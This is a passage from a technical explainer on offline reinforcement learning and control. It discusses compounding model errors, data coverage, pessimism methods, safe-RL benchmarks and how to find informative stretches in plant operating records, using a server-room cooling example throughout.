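Under the operator's rule, differences shrink by 30 per cent at each step, so the accumulated error never exceeds 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 degrees. With a gain of 4, which is still stable, the error could reach 1 degree. A model can therefore pass a long rollout test under the operator and do much worse under a new controller, even if its one-step errors are no larger.

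Some methods train a model to predict many steps at once. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) notes that learning a separate prediction for each future step partly avoids compounding errors. But *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) found that multi-step training alone did not stop the drift in a simulated balancing task. In model predictive control (MPC), each new measurement corrects the starting state of the next plan, but the same wrong model still predicts what follows.

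### What held-out records can't test

Statistical theory supports testing a model on held-out rows only when new data come from the same distribution as the recorded data. A new controller changes that distribution. Fabiani (2026), in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems*, for example, derives guarantees for learned controllers by assuming that the samples are independent and come from one fixed distribution.

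A learned controller leaves the recorded region even when it works well. If a network adds a constant 0.2 units to the operator's action, the small room settles 0.5 × 0.2/0.3 = 0.33 degrees warmer than before. Lippi derives a general form of this shift for a network that assists a stabilizing controller, and shows that the shift is nonzero whenever the network's errors affect the plant.

A low average error can also hide a few large ones. *Mismatched No More* (2021) notes that a policy may steer toward the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. It adds that a policy may also never take the actions that would expose an inaccurate model's errors. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in experiments that better one-step predictions did not always go with better control.

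The simulation lemma makes clear which errors matter. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, and *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) gives an exact version for any policy:

predicted value - true value = γ/(1 - γ) × average of [V(predicted next state) - V(true next state)]

V is the long-run value that the model predicts from a state under the policy, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. If the next state is random, V stands for the expected value over the possible next states. The average covers the states and actions that the new policy visits in the real plant, with earlier visits weighted more heavily.

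We can check this with the gain of 2.2, using costs in place of values and γ = 0.9. The true room reaches its target after one step, so only that step contributes. The false model predicts a deviation of 0.56 instead of 0, and a future cost of 0.44 from there. Multiplying that cost by 0.9 gives 0.39, the difference between 1.39 and 1.00 in the table of gains. The same calculation gives zero over the states the operator visits and the actions it takes there.

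*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses another version, which averages over the policy's visits in the learned model. An engineer can simulate those visits before installing the controller, but the log may not contain the true next states needed to measure the model's error there. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in predicted value is at most 2γ/(1 - γ)² times the average share of misplaced probability. If that share is 0.1 per cent, the predicted value can be wrong by up to 0.18 when γ is 0.9 and the highest possible value is 10, and by up to 19.8 when γ is 0.99 and the highest possible value is 100.

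*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one bound on the error in a learned model's estimate of a policy's return. The bound has two terms, one for the model's error on the recorded data and one for the difference between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. Testing the model on held-out recorded data measures only the first term.

### Putting a number on coverage

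A concentrability coefficient measures how well records cover a policy. For each combination of state and action, the engineer divides the share of time the policy spends there by that combination's share of the records. The largest of these ratios is the coefficient, C. The model's average error over the policy's visits is at most C times its average error over the records.

If a new policy spends 20 per cent of its time at a combination that makes up 0.1 per cent of the log, C is at least 200. A model with an average error of 0.01 degrees on the log could then have an average error of 2 degrees under the new policy. If the policy uses a combination that the log lacks, C is infinite. Every change to the gain of the small room's operator produces such a combination.

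Ross and Bagnell used such coefficients to bound how much worse a learned policy can be than any comparison policy. Apart from planning errors, the bound is the model's average error on the data, multiplied by a factor for the horizon and by the mean of two coefficients, one for the comparison policy and one for the learned policy. The first is unavoidable, because a learned policy can't be expected to match one that spends its time where there are few data. The second depends on the learned policy, which isn't known before training. When all the data come from an existing policy, this second coefficient can be arbitrarily large, and the learned policy can be arbitrarily worse than the existing one.

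Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy for long-run reward from fixed records, with no new trials. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes a result for problems with finitely many states. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the best policy's coefficient, and if that coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data.

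That result treats each state and action as separate, so nothing learned about one applies to another. In the log from the small room's two shifts, a gain of 2.2 has an infinite coefficient because neither operator used it. Yet if the room is linear and the disturbances are independent, the gains of 0.8 and 0.6 are enough to determine a and b and to predict the effect of 2.2. Coefficients are therefore of little use for a plant whose equations are known, and much more useful for a flexible model that makes few assumptions.

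### How much data the worst plants require

Some researchers have calculated how much data any algorithm would need if it had to work for every plant of a given type. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, assume that someone chooses the logging policy without knowing the plant and never changes it. With A possible actions, S states and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes needed for a result within ε of the best grows as

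A^min(S-1, H) / ε²

For three fan settings, hourly episodes of 12 steps and at least 13 states, the first factor is 3¹², or 531,441. The worst plants work like a combination lock: only one sequence of actions leads to the best result, and a policy designed without knowing the sequence will rarely produce it. The growth remains exponential even if the logging policy is nearly optimal. However, the task is manageable if either the horizon or the number of states stays small.

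Xiao and colleagues also criticize the usual benchmarks because nearly all the promising results come from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. An experienced operator may well be near-optimal, but the small room's operator adds no noise.

Other results assume conditions that make learning easier. Many algorithms estimate a value function, the long-run reward expected after each action in each state. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes a case where this function is exactly linear in d known features and the data vary in all d of them. Such data would typically be enough for ordinary prediction, but offline reinforcement learning still needs at least on the order of (d/2)^H samples in the worst case.

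Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume even better conditions. Every policy's coefficient is at most 16, and the learner has only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, which can be arbitrarily large. Their construction includes data from states that no policy can reach, and this data makes it hard to tell which patterns matter. A second theorem allows only data that real policies could have collected. The number of samples needed then grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coefficient or the horizon.

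These are worst cases, and a real server room does not have the structure of a combination lock. An algorithm that needs less data must rely on some additional property of the plant or the records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) gives an efficient algorithm that needs data covering only a near-optimal policy, provided the learner can represent two particular functions. Without that coverage, the algorithm can still compete with the best policy the data cover. Methods that penalize unfamiliar actions have a similar aim.

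### Sixteen models of a fusion plasma

A tokamak holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, and its controller adjusts the voltages of the magnetic coils every millisecond. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how the coverage of the training data affects models of such a plasma and the controllers trained on them. The reference was a physics solver calibrated to one discharge of EXL-50U, a tokamak in China.

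The researchers either fixed or varied the physical parameters of the plasma, and either held the target for its electric current constant or ramped it up or down, which gave four conditions. They collected one dataset from the solver for each condition, using the same controller with the same random noise added to its actions. For each dataset, they trained separate Transformers, a type of neural network, on 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 rollouts, which made 16 models. They tested each model on new data from all four conditions.

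With the narrowest dataset, ten times more data reduced the error in familiar conditions from 0.345 to 0.135, but the average error in the other three conditions rose from 0.960 to 1.060. An engineer who tested only in familiar conditions would have seen steady improvement. Only with the dataset that varied both factors did the average error over all four conditions fall with each increase in data, from 0.528 to 0.381.

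Shi and colleagues then trained a controller inside each of the four models with 5,000 rollouts and ran it unchanged in the solver. They gave each controller six tests of 400 steps. In each test, the controller had to move the current to one of three levels under normal or altered physics.

| Varied in the training data | Error in matching conditions | Average error, all four conditions | Tests completed | Average share of 400 steps reached | Shortest run |
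|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.135 | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 37.5% |
| Physics | 0.157 | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Current target | 0.124 | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 68.2% |
| Both | 0.437 | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 43.2% |

The model with the lowest average error produced a controller whose worst run ended after 43.2 per cent of the test. The model trained with varied physics alone had nearly twice the average error, but its controller's worst run lasted for 94.2 per cent of the test. This second model was also the least accurate of the four on current ramps with normal physics, with an error of 1.400, although the control task included ramping the current. Its controller may have happened to avoid the states where the model was most wrong, which *Mismatched No More* suggests is possible.

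All five failures happened with normal physics. Every controller completed all three tests with altered physics, even the two whose training data had never varied the physics.

Shi and colleagues trained a second set of controllers with random noise added to their actions, a common way to make a controller more robust. These controllers completed 5 of 24 tests, compared with 19 for the first set, and the average run length fell from 373 steps to 208.

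The study ran its tests in a solver, not on a tokamak, so they don't include differences between the solver and a real plasma. It trained one controller for each combination of dataset and training method and ran each test once, so the order of the three broader datasets depends on a single failed run each, and another random seed might reverse it. The models trained on varied physics also received the physical parameters as inputs, while the other two did not, so coverage may not explain all the differences between them. Matching the number of rollouts also doesn't equalize the information in the datasets, because a varied rollout contains more.

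The added noise also makes these datasets unlike most operating records, because it gave even the narrowest dataset some excitation. The small-room operator's log lacks this. A model trained on ordinary records could therefore be wrong about the effects of actions even in familiar conditions, where the narrow tokamak model did well.

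## Does staying close to the records make a learned controller safe?

The operator kept the small room within two degrees of its target, and a planner becomes unreliable when it chooses actions that the operator never took. One remedy is to keep the new controller close to the old one. Most offline reinforcement learning methods do this through pessimism, which means penalizing or forbidding actions whose effects can't be determined from the records.

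### How pessimism works

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to return the recorded action for each recorded state, regardless of how well the action worked. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from 2021, also learns only from recorded actions, but it gives more weight to actions that led to better results than usual. Because the weight grows exponentially with the estimated advantage, a few rows with large advantages can dominate the training, as Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. In the small room, IQL would choose the same actions as behaviour cloning, because the log contains only one action for each temperature.

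Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets the controller consider unrecorded actions but lowers their estimated values, the long-run rewards expected from them. Besides fitting the values to the records, training minimizes

α × [log(sum of exp(value) over all actions) - average value of the recorded actions]

where α sets the strength of the pessimism. Suppose the current estimates are 2 for a recorded action and 3 for an unrecorded one. The first term pushes the recorded action down with a strength of 0.27 and the unrecorded one with a strength of 0.73. The second term pushes the recorded action up with a strength of 1. On balance the recorded action rises and the unrecorded one falls, each with a strength of 0.73. Bloor and colleagues explain the method to process engineers in terms of costs, where it overestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions.

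MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, apply pessimism to a learned dynamics model. They train an ensemble, which is a set of models that differ in their random starting values or training rows, and treat disagreement among the models as a sign of ignorance. MOPO looks for the policy with the highest average value of

Σ γ^t [r(x(t), u(t)) - λ D(x(t), u(t))]

over rollouts in the learned model. Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor, D the disagreement and λ the weight of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures disagreement by the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. The example below uses the square root of that, so that D is in degrees.

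Suppose three models of the small room have the pairs (0.74, 0.05), (0.78, 0.1) and (0.82, 0.15), all of which fit the operator's log perfectly. The room is one degree too warm, the planner looks one step ahead, and the reward is minus the square of the average predicted deviation. The planner compares the operator's action with the action that would be ideal under the middle model if the fans had no top speed.

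| Action | Predicted deviations | Reward | Disagreement | Reward with λ = 2 | True deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.8 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | -0.49 | 0 | -0.49 | 0.70 |
| -7.8 | 0.35, 0, -0.35 | 0 | 0.29 | -0.57 | -2.80 |

Without the penalty, the planner picks -7.8 and overcools the room by 2.8 degrees. With a penalty weight of λ = 2, it picks the operator's action. The choice changes at a λ of about 1.7, so a weight of 1 would have been too small.

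When the models disagree by more than a threshold, MOReL ends the simulated rollout in a state with a very low reward instead of applying a gradual penalty. A threshold of 0.2 degrees would also rule out -7.8.

Researchers still use modified versions of these methods. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts rollouts short where the models disagree, as MOReL does. Without this step, the new policy performed worse than the one it was supposed to improve. *UNIQ* (2026) needs no dynamics model. It applies the penalty to the values by subtracting a multiple of their spread from their mean. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) argues that penalizing each state and action separately overlooks uncertainty about the dynamics as a whole, and includes that uncertainty in the objective. Other recent methods train a generative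 network to propose actions like those in the records and then choose among its proposals.

### What the theory promises

For model-based pessimism, a short argument leads to a guarantee. Suppose that for every policy, the total penalty is at least as large as the model's error in predicting that policy's return. The penalized prediction is then never higher than the true return, and never lower than the true return minus twice the penalty. The learned policy has the highest penalized prediction, so for any other policy

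true return of the learned policy ≥ true return of the other policy - 2 × penalty of the other policy

A policy that the records cover well has a small penalty, so the learned policy is nearly as good as the best such policy. It is also at least as good as the operator, whose penalty in the small room is zero. With limited data, both comparisons hold only up to a statistical error, which shrinks as the records grow. This guarantee is more useful than one that requires data about every policy, because operators never supply such data.

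The argument depends on the penalty being at least as large as the model's error. In the table, the model predicts a reward of 0 for the action -7.8, and the true reward is -(2.8²), or -7.84. λ would have to be at least 27 to cover this error, and with that weight the planner would copy the operator at every temperature in the log. The engineer can't work out the required weight from the log, because the log doesn't record the true effect of -7.8.

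Even a valid guarantee concerns average reward and doesn't ensure that the plant stays within its limits. Suppose one policy saves €100 a day and never overheats the servers. Another saves €120 a day but overheats them once in 1,000 days, with a penalty of €10,000 in the reward. The second policy averages €110 a day, so it is better by the theorem's standard. If the operators sometimes crossed a limit to save energy, the best policy that the records cover may do so too.

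### Models that agree and are wrong

In the small room, the amount of disagreement within an ensemble, which is supposed to reveal where data are missing, depends on the starting values the engineer gives the models. Suppose many linear models start with random values of a and b around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and learn from the operator's log by gradient descent. Training moves each model to the nearest pair of values that fits the log. The models' values of b' then average -0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.08, although the true value is 0.5.

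When the temperature was one degree too warm, the MPC planner chose the action -1.36. For this action, the models predict an average deviation of 0.89 degrees with a spread of 0.04. The true deviation is 0.42 degrees, so the error is about eleven times the spread. If all the models had started at exactly zero, their predictions would have been identical and the penalty would have been zero for every action.

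*UNIQ* cites research in which ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, but notes that the scale of the disagreement varies by task. It therefore rescales the disagreement with conformal calibration, a statistical method that typically uses errors on held-out data. For the small room, the held-out rows would all follow the operator's rule, so their errors would not show how large the penalty for other actions should be.

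Ensembles can also miss a change in the plant itself. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict how a simulated robot arm pushes a block, using features from a fixed image-processing network. They then changed the simulation mid-run.

| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
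| Higher friction | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | not affected by physics | × 1.13 |

An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of normal runs went off in only 2 per cent of runs on the slippery floor. Further tests showed that the models used the block's position in earlier images but hardly used its motion. Khan and Šiljak trace this to the training data, in which friction never varied and the block moved only while the arm touched it, so its motion added almost no information. A more diverse ensemble would therefore probably not fix the problem. The difference between each prediction and the next observation did double on the slippery floor, but a planner can measure it only after acting.

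The experiment used one task and three models trained much less than the published model, although the main finding about motion also held for the published model. Khan and Šiljak do not claim that MOPO and MOReL fail, since those methods use a few physical measurements instead of images. A server-room model could still have the same weakness. If the filters were clean throughout the log, no model in the ensemble was trained on data showing what clogged filters do.

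### Adding an explicit safety limit

Constrained offline reinforcement learning scores safety violations separately from reward and searches for the policy with the highest reward whose average violation score stays below a limit. Bloor and colleagues caution that such a constraint still allows individual violations, while process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step.

Some newer methods estimate the worst future violation from each state, assuming the best available actions. A state is feasible if some policy can avoid violations forever. In the small room with limited fans, 9 degrees above target is feasible, while 11 degrees is infeasible even though it is within the limit of 12. FISOR, from 2024, learns from the records which states are feasible and uses a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to propose actions. FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues,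 uses a faster network. It raises the reward in feasible states, reduces violations in infeasible ones, and penalizes distance from the recorded action in both. When running, it generates several candidate actions and discards those it predicts will lead to a violation.

The usual benchmark, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), consists of 38 simulated tasks in robot control, navigation and driving, according to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Keswani and colleagues used 26 of these tasks in their tests. Returns in the table are scaled so that the worst recorded episode scores 0 and the best scores 1. LSPC and CPQ are two earlier constrained methods.

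| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Average return, Safety-Gymnasium | Average return, Bullet | Average return, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 of 26 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| CPQ | 12 of 26 | 0.05 | 0.32 | -0.06 |
| LSPC | 15 of 26 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| FISOR | 26 of 26 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | 26 of 26 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Copying all the records failed everywhere, because the records include violations and a controller that copies them repeats those violations. CPQ met the limit in all nine driving tasks, but its returns were lower than those of the worst recorded drive. FOCAL and FISOR did much better, and FOCAL gave up less reward in the two groups of robot tasks. *DexDICE* (2026) was tested on a revised version of all 38 tasks and met the limit on 31. It imitates ten safe and ten high-performing demonstrations and uses the rest of the records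 for support.

These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. The benchmark averages cost over episodes, and in Safety-Gymnasium the limit is 10 per episode, so a policy can commit violations in every episode and still count as safe. The average can also hide differences between training runs. In one navigation task, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 of the limit over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.10, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit.

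### Records without accidents

DSRL's records contain many violations, from which a method can learn where the boundary lies. A well-run plant's records contain few or none. For example, the small room's log doesn't show a server failing at 12 degrees, or a room at 11 degrees where no fan speed can prevent a failure.

In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed every unsafe row from the records of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Trained on the remaining data, FISOR exceeded the cost limit on all 17. In a navigation task called CarButton1, its cost was 28 times the limit, compared with 0.26 times the limit in the test by Keswani and colleagues, whose data included violations. The two studies prepared their data differently, so the comparison is rough, but the missing violations are the most likely reason for most of the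 gap. Without examples of violations, FISOR had no data showing which states were dangerous, and it optimized for reward.

Xue and colleagues' method, PROCO, takes the missing knowledge from a written description of the limit. A large language model turns the description into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe, with a margin. A dynamics model learned from the records then simulates short continuations from recorded states, and PROCO trains the safety estimate on those that end in a violation. The researchers kept 100 unsafe rows per task to check the program.

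| Method | Tasks within the limit, alone | Tasks within the limit, with PROCO | Average return, alone | Average return, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

PROCO made all three methods much safer but cut their return by half or more. It also needs the dynamics model to be accurate near the boundary. In the small room, suppose the program correctly labels 12 degrees as a failure but the dynamics model is the false pair (0.78, 0.1). At 11 degrees with the fans at their maximum of 2 units, this model predicts 0.78 × 11 - 0.2 = 8.4 degrees, so the state looks recoverable. The true result is 11.1, and the servers fail a few steps later. In the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn, longer simulations made PROCO less safe.

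### Small errors in a copy

A copy can act much as the operator did in every recorded state and still take the plant into states the records don't cover. Suppose a steady heat load adds 0.6 degrees to the small room at every step, and the operator's rule holds the room at exactly two degrees above target. The copy is a set of decision trees whose cooling action is 0.1 units too weak when the room is warm. Trees return a constant beyond the edge of their data, so the copy's action stays at -1.5 when the room is more than two degrees above target.

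At two degrees, the copy lets the room warm to 2.2 - 0.75 + 0.6 = 2.05. The operator would now use -1.64, but the copy stays at -1.5, and the temperature rises to 2.11 and then 2.17. The temperature passes 12 degrees after 32 steps, or 2 hours and 40 minutes. The copy's error was never more than 0.1 units in any state in the log, so it would have appeared accurate in a test on held-out rows.

Xue and colleagues saw a similar drift in a task where a four-legged robot runs around a circle without crossing two boundaries. FISOR trains its policy by weighted copying of recorded actions, but when trained without unsafe examples, the robot left the recorded region and crossed the boundaries. Plain behaviour cloning on the violation-free records also exceeded the limit in all 17 tasks. Small errors may not fully explain this result, because the researchers deliberately kept states from which a violation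 was already unavoidable, and a perfect copy would have repeated the actions that led to those states.

### Two proposals for chemical plants

Two designs from Imperial College London and Shell apply pessimism or correction while the controller is running, so an engineer can adjust it without retraining. Both start from simulated records of a polymer reactor that can overheat uncontrollably. Ordinary feedback controllers with randomly chosen settings generated 100 runs of records for each task.

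Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, train one model to predict the long-run reward of each recorded action. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns what recorded combinations of state and action look like. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations poorly, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Every 30 minutes the controller searches for the action with the highest

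predicted reward - 0.08 × unfamiliarity - 0.04 × (change from the last action)²

The search takes about a quarter of a second. HOFLON's total reward averaged 13,044 over 100 simulated start-ups, compared with 10,583 for IQL and 10,135 for the original controllers. In a second test, which involved changing the grade of paper on a simulated paper machine, HOFLON improved control of ash and moisture but slightly worsened control of the paper's weight.

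The penalty doesn't rule out an unfamiliar action if its predicted reward is high enough, and Durkin and colleagues acknowledge that the optimizer may still exploit errors in the reward model. Their records are also better than most because they cover a hundred controller settings. A plant that has run for years on one setting lacks this kind of variation, which let the engineer recover b from the small room's two shifts.

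In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) leave the learned policy unchanged and correct each action before it reaches the reactor. A second network predicts a cost from the state and the action. Its structure makes the cost convex in the action, so for any state, adjusting the action to lower the cost can't lead to a false minimum. The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 the best.

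| Task | Recorded controllers | Behaviour cloning | Behaviour cloning, corrected | IQL | IQL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 39.4 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Change to a lower grade | 52.6 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Change to a higher grade | 41.4 | 4.7 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Mean | 44.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly helped the weak policy but barely helped the strong one. In start-up, it slightly lowered IQL's average but raised its worst run from 72.7 to 81.1, and the worst run may matter more than the average in a plant that can overheat.

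An ordinary network explained 99 per cent of the variance in cost, compared with 73 per cent for the convex one, yet corrections based on it worked less well. The two networks often disagreed about whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature. As with the tied models of the small room, a good fit to the records did not guarantee that a model had learned the effect of the action.

These experiments score a controller by how far the temperature and concentration are from their targets, not by whether it violates a limit, even though the title includes the word "safe". The correction has no penalty for unfamiliar actions, so only the step size and the physical range of the controls keep it near the records. Both designs have so far run only in simulation.

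### How much to imitate

Behaviour cloning, which strictly imitates the recorded controllers, scored 4.7, far worse than the average controller it learned from. Many of those controllers reacted slowly, and the copy learned to be slow in a task that needed quick action.

A controller that imitates the records less can improve more, but it depends more on its model. The three models from the first example show how sensitive this balance is. The planner may now choose any action when the room is one degree too warm.

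| Penalty weight λ | Chosen action | True deviation after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -7.80 | -2.80 |
| 1 | -5.76 | -1.78 |
| 2 | -3.72 | -0.76 |
| 3 | -1.68 | 0.26 |
| 4 | -0.80 | 0.70 |

A weight of 4 reproduces the operator exactly, including the slow recovery. With a weight of 3, the planner leaves an error of about a quarter of a degree where the operator leaves 0.7. But when the room is two degrees too warm, the planner chooses -9.5 and sends the room to 2.5 degrees below target, outside the range that the operator always maintained. This happens because the possible reward is larger, so the same penalty restrains the planner less. All the planners in the table use the same three models, which fit the log perfectly, so an engineer can't tell from the log which weight is safe.

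## Where can the missing information come from?

The choice of penalty weight in the last example depended on one missing number, the effect of the fans on the next temperature. An engineer can get it only from rows in which something other than the temperature changed the fan setting. Most plants already have a few such rows, and a deliberate test can add more if needed.

### Accidental experiments

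Plant staff change a target, switch product grades, restart after maintenance, or lose a piece of equipment for an hour. Each event changes an action for a reason other than the latest measurement, as the shift change in the small room did.

Even a short failure can be very informative. Suppose the link to the fans breaks for half an hour while the small room is one degree too warm, and the fans stay at their usual speed, so that u = 0. The next six rows follow x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + w(t), and without disturbances the deviation would climb to 1.77 degrees. If the disturbances are independent and spread evenly between -0.6 and 0.6 degrees, these six rows give a with a standard error of about 0.11. The ordinary rows give the multiplier 0.7 almost exactly, so b = (a - 0.7)/0.8 has a standard error of about 0.14, a precision that required 2,000 rows from the two shifts.

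The calculation assumes that nothing else changed. If the same fault also shut down some servers, the room would warm more slowly and the engineer would underestimate a. An estimate of 0.9 instead of 1.1 gives b = 0.25, half the true value.

During start-ups, operators often follow a written schedule, so their actions depend more on the clock than on the measurements. The plant also passes through states it never visits in normal running. But cold equipment and half-filled vessels may follow different equations, so an effect measured during a start-up may not hold later. Grade changes are useful because customers' orders usually determine their timing, and those orders have little to do with disturbances inside the plant.

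A model predictive controller creates variation when it reaches a limit. While the fans are at top speed, the action stays constant as the temperature varies, so it no longer follows the usual rule. Zhu, Yan and Zhu, in *MPC closed-loop identification without excitation*, propose changing the rule on purpose. Their method gives the controller's penalty on moving each action two possible values and switches between them. With three actions, this creates eight controllers, but four are enough when engineers fit a separate model for each measurement.

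In 100 simulations of a plant with three actions and two measurements, each producing 30,000 rows of data, switching between controllers led to accurate models, while using a single fixed controller led to poor ones. The plant ran no worse during the test than before it, and usually ran better, because a short preliminary trial had found a better penalty. That improvement was possible because the simulated controller used a wrong model and so was imperfectly tuned at the start.

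Zhu and colleagues also warn against a common check, in which engineers simulate a plant from its recorded actions and compare the simulation with the measurements. Under good control, even a perfect model does badly on this check, with an error variance larger than that of the measurements. This happens because the simulation error contains the full effect of the disturbances, whereas feedback has removed much of that effect from the measurements.

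### Finding the informative stretches

Useful rows are hard to find by eye. *Hierarchical Multilabel Segmentation for System Identification Using Historical Data* (S and Rengaswamy, 2019) describes them as scattered among long disturbances, interruptions and stretches with hardly any variation.

Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues (2015), in *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data*, automated the search. Their program applies four tests, starting with the cheapest:

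- The target changes by more than 0.2 per cent of its range. In manual mode, the action has to change instead.
- The measurement then varies by more than a small threshold.
- The information matrix is far enough from having no inverse.
- Past actions improve the prediction of the measurement beyond what past measurements alone can do. Statisticians call this Granger causality.

The program ignores stretches of data recorded in automatic mode with a constant target. Such data can be informative in theory, but in the researchers' experience they very rarely lead to useful models, even very simple ones.

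The search covered 37 months of records from 195 control loops in a chemical plant, with a reading every 15 seconds. It took less than three hours and accepted about 1.45 per cent of the samples. It found all the identification experiments that the plant's engineers had carried out in those years.

| Type of loop | Number of loops | Stretches accepted, manual mode | Stretches accepted, automatic mode |
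|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 58 | 460 | 39,141 |
| Level | 54 | 616 | 146 |
| Temperature | 50 | 72 | 41 |
| Pressure | 26 | 312 | 47 |
| Density | 7 | 425 | 102 |

The figure of 1.45 per cent overstates how much usable data the other loops supplied, because flow loops in automatic mode, whose targets changed often, account for almost 99 per cent of the accepted samples. The 50 temperature loops, which most resemble the small room, supplied 113 stretches averaging about 18 minutes, or roughly 40 minutes of usable data per loop in three years. Looser thresholds would have accepted more, but the order of magnitude shows how little accidental experimentation occurs in a steady plant.

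The third test uses the condition number, the ratio of the information matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. For the small room's operator, who follows the rule exactly, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the ratio is infinite. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 degree, random nudges to the fans with a standard deviation of 0.05 units lower the ratio to about 2,100, and nudges with a standard deviation of 0.5 units lower it to 24. Shardt and Huang, in *Data Quality Assessment for System Identification*, give 10,000 as a threshold that engineers often use, while Bittencourt and colleagues required a ratio below 500.

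A good condition number doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. The log with nudges of 0.05 units passes the threshold of 10,000 whether it has 400 rows or 40,000, but the standard error of b is 1.0 with 400 rows and 0.1 with 40,000. This is why the search needs its last test, the Granger test. In one temperature loop, an outside disturbance moved the measurement a great deal while the action hardly changed, and only the Granger test rejected that stretch of data.

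Shardt and Huang tried their index on a steam-heated laboratory tank. They kept the temperature target fixed and changed the water level and a drain valve to create four operating conditions. The time constant is the time a plant takes to complete about 63 per cent of its response to a step. The table compares the time constants from separate step tests with those implied by the published model coefficients.

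| Operating condition | Condition number | Time constant, step test | Time constant, routine records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 52 s | 76 s |
| B | 5.1 | 73 s | 200 s |
| C | 2.0 | 133 s | 333 s |
| D | 29.3 | 56 s | 100 s |

Shardt and Huang consider the two sets of models close, allowing for errors in the step tests. But the routine records made the tank look slower in every case, and the estimate for the condition with the best index was off by a factor of 2.5.

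Confounded rows can also pass the Granger test, because past fan speeds do improve the prediction of the temperature on the mornings of the nine o'clock job. The method in Ribeiro and Aguirre's *Selecting Transients Automatically for the Identification of Models for an Oil Well*, illustrated on a deep-water well, has the same weakness. It scores each window of routine data by how much the signals change and how strongly those changes correlate with the chosen input. An engineer can use such scores to decide where to look, but somebody still has to find out why the action changed.

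The engineer also has to know that the plant stayed the same across the stretches, because comparing the shifts gave half the true b when the room behaved differently on cool nights. Shardt and Shah, in *Segmentation Methods for Model Identification from Historical Process Data*, tested an earlier version of the search by Bittencourt and colleagues and found that it usually cut records into too many pieces. They reduced the number by merging neighbouring pieces in which the output fluctuated by a similar amount relative to the input. Merging too much, however, can mix data from two different plants. Shardt, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Data Quality Assessment for System Identification in the Age of Big Data*, still list the number of pieces and the choice of thresholds as unsolved problems.

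### What one change of target is worth

Shardt and Huang later simulated a heated tank to measure how much information a single event in the records can add. The tank had a time constant of 200 seconds and a delay of 30 seconds. At each of several sampling rates, they ran 100 simulations of 5,000 seconds with a constant target and 100 with a single step in the target halfway through.

When the record included one step in the target, the estimated time constant had a standard deviation of about 5.5 seconds. With a constant target, it was 90 seconds, even after the researchers discarded estimates above 400 seconds. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, a record with a constant target would have to be roughly 270 times longer to give the same precision.

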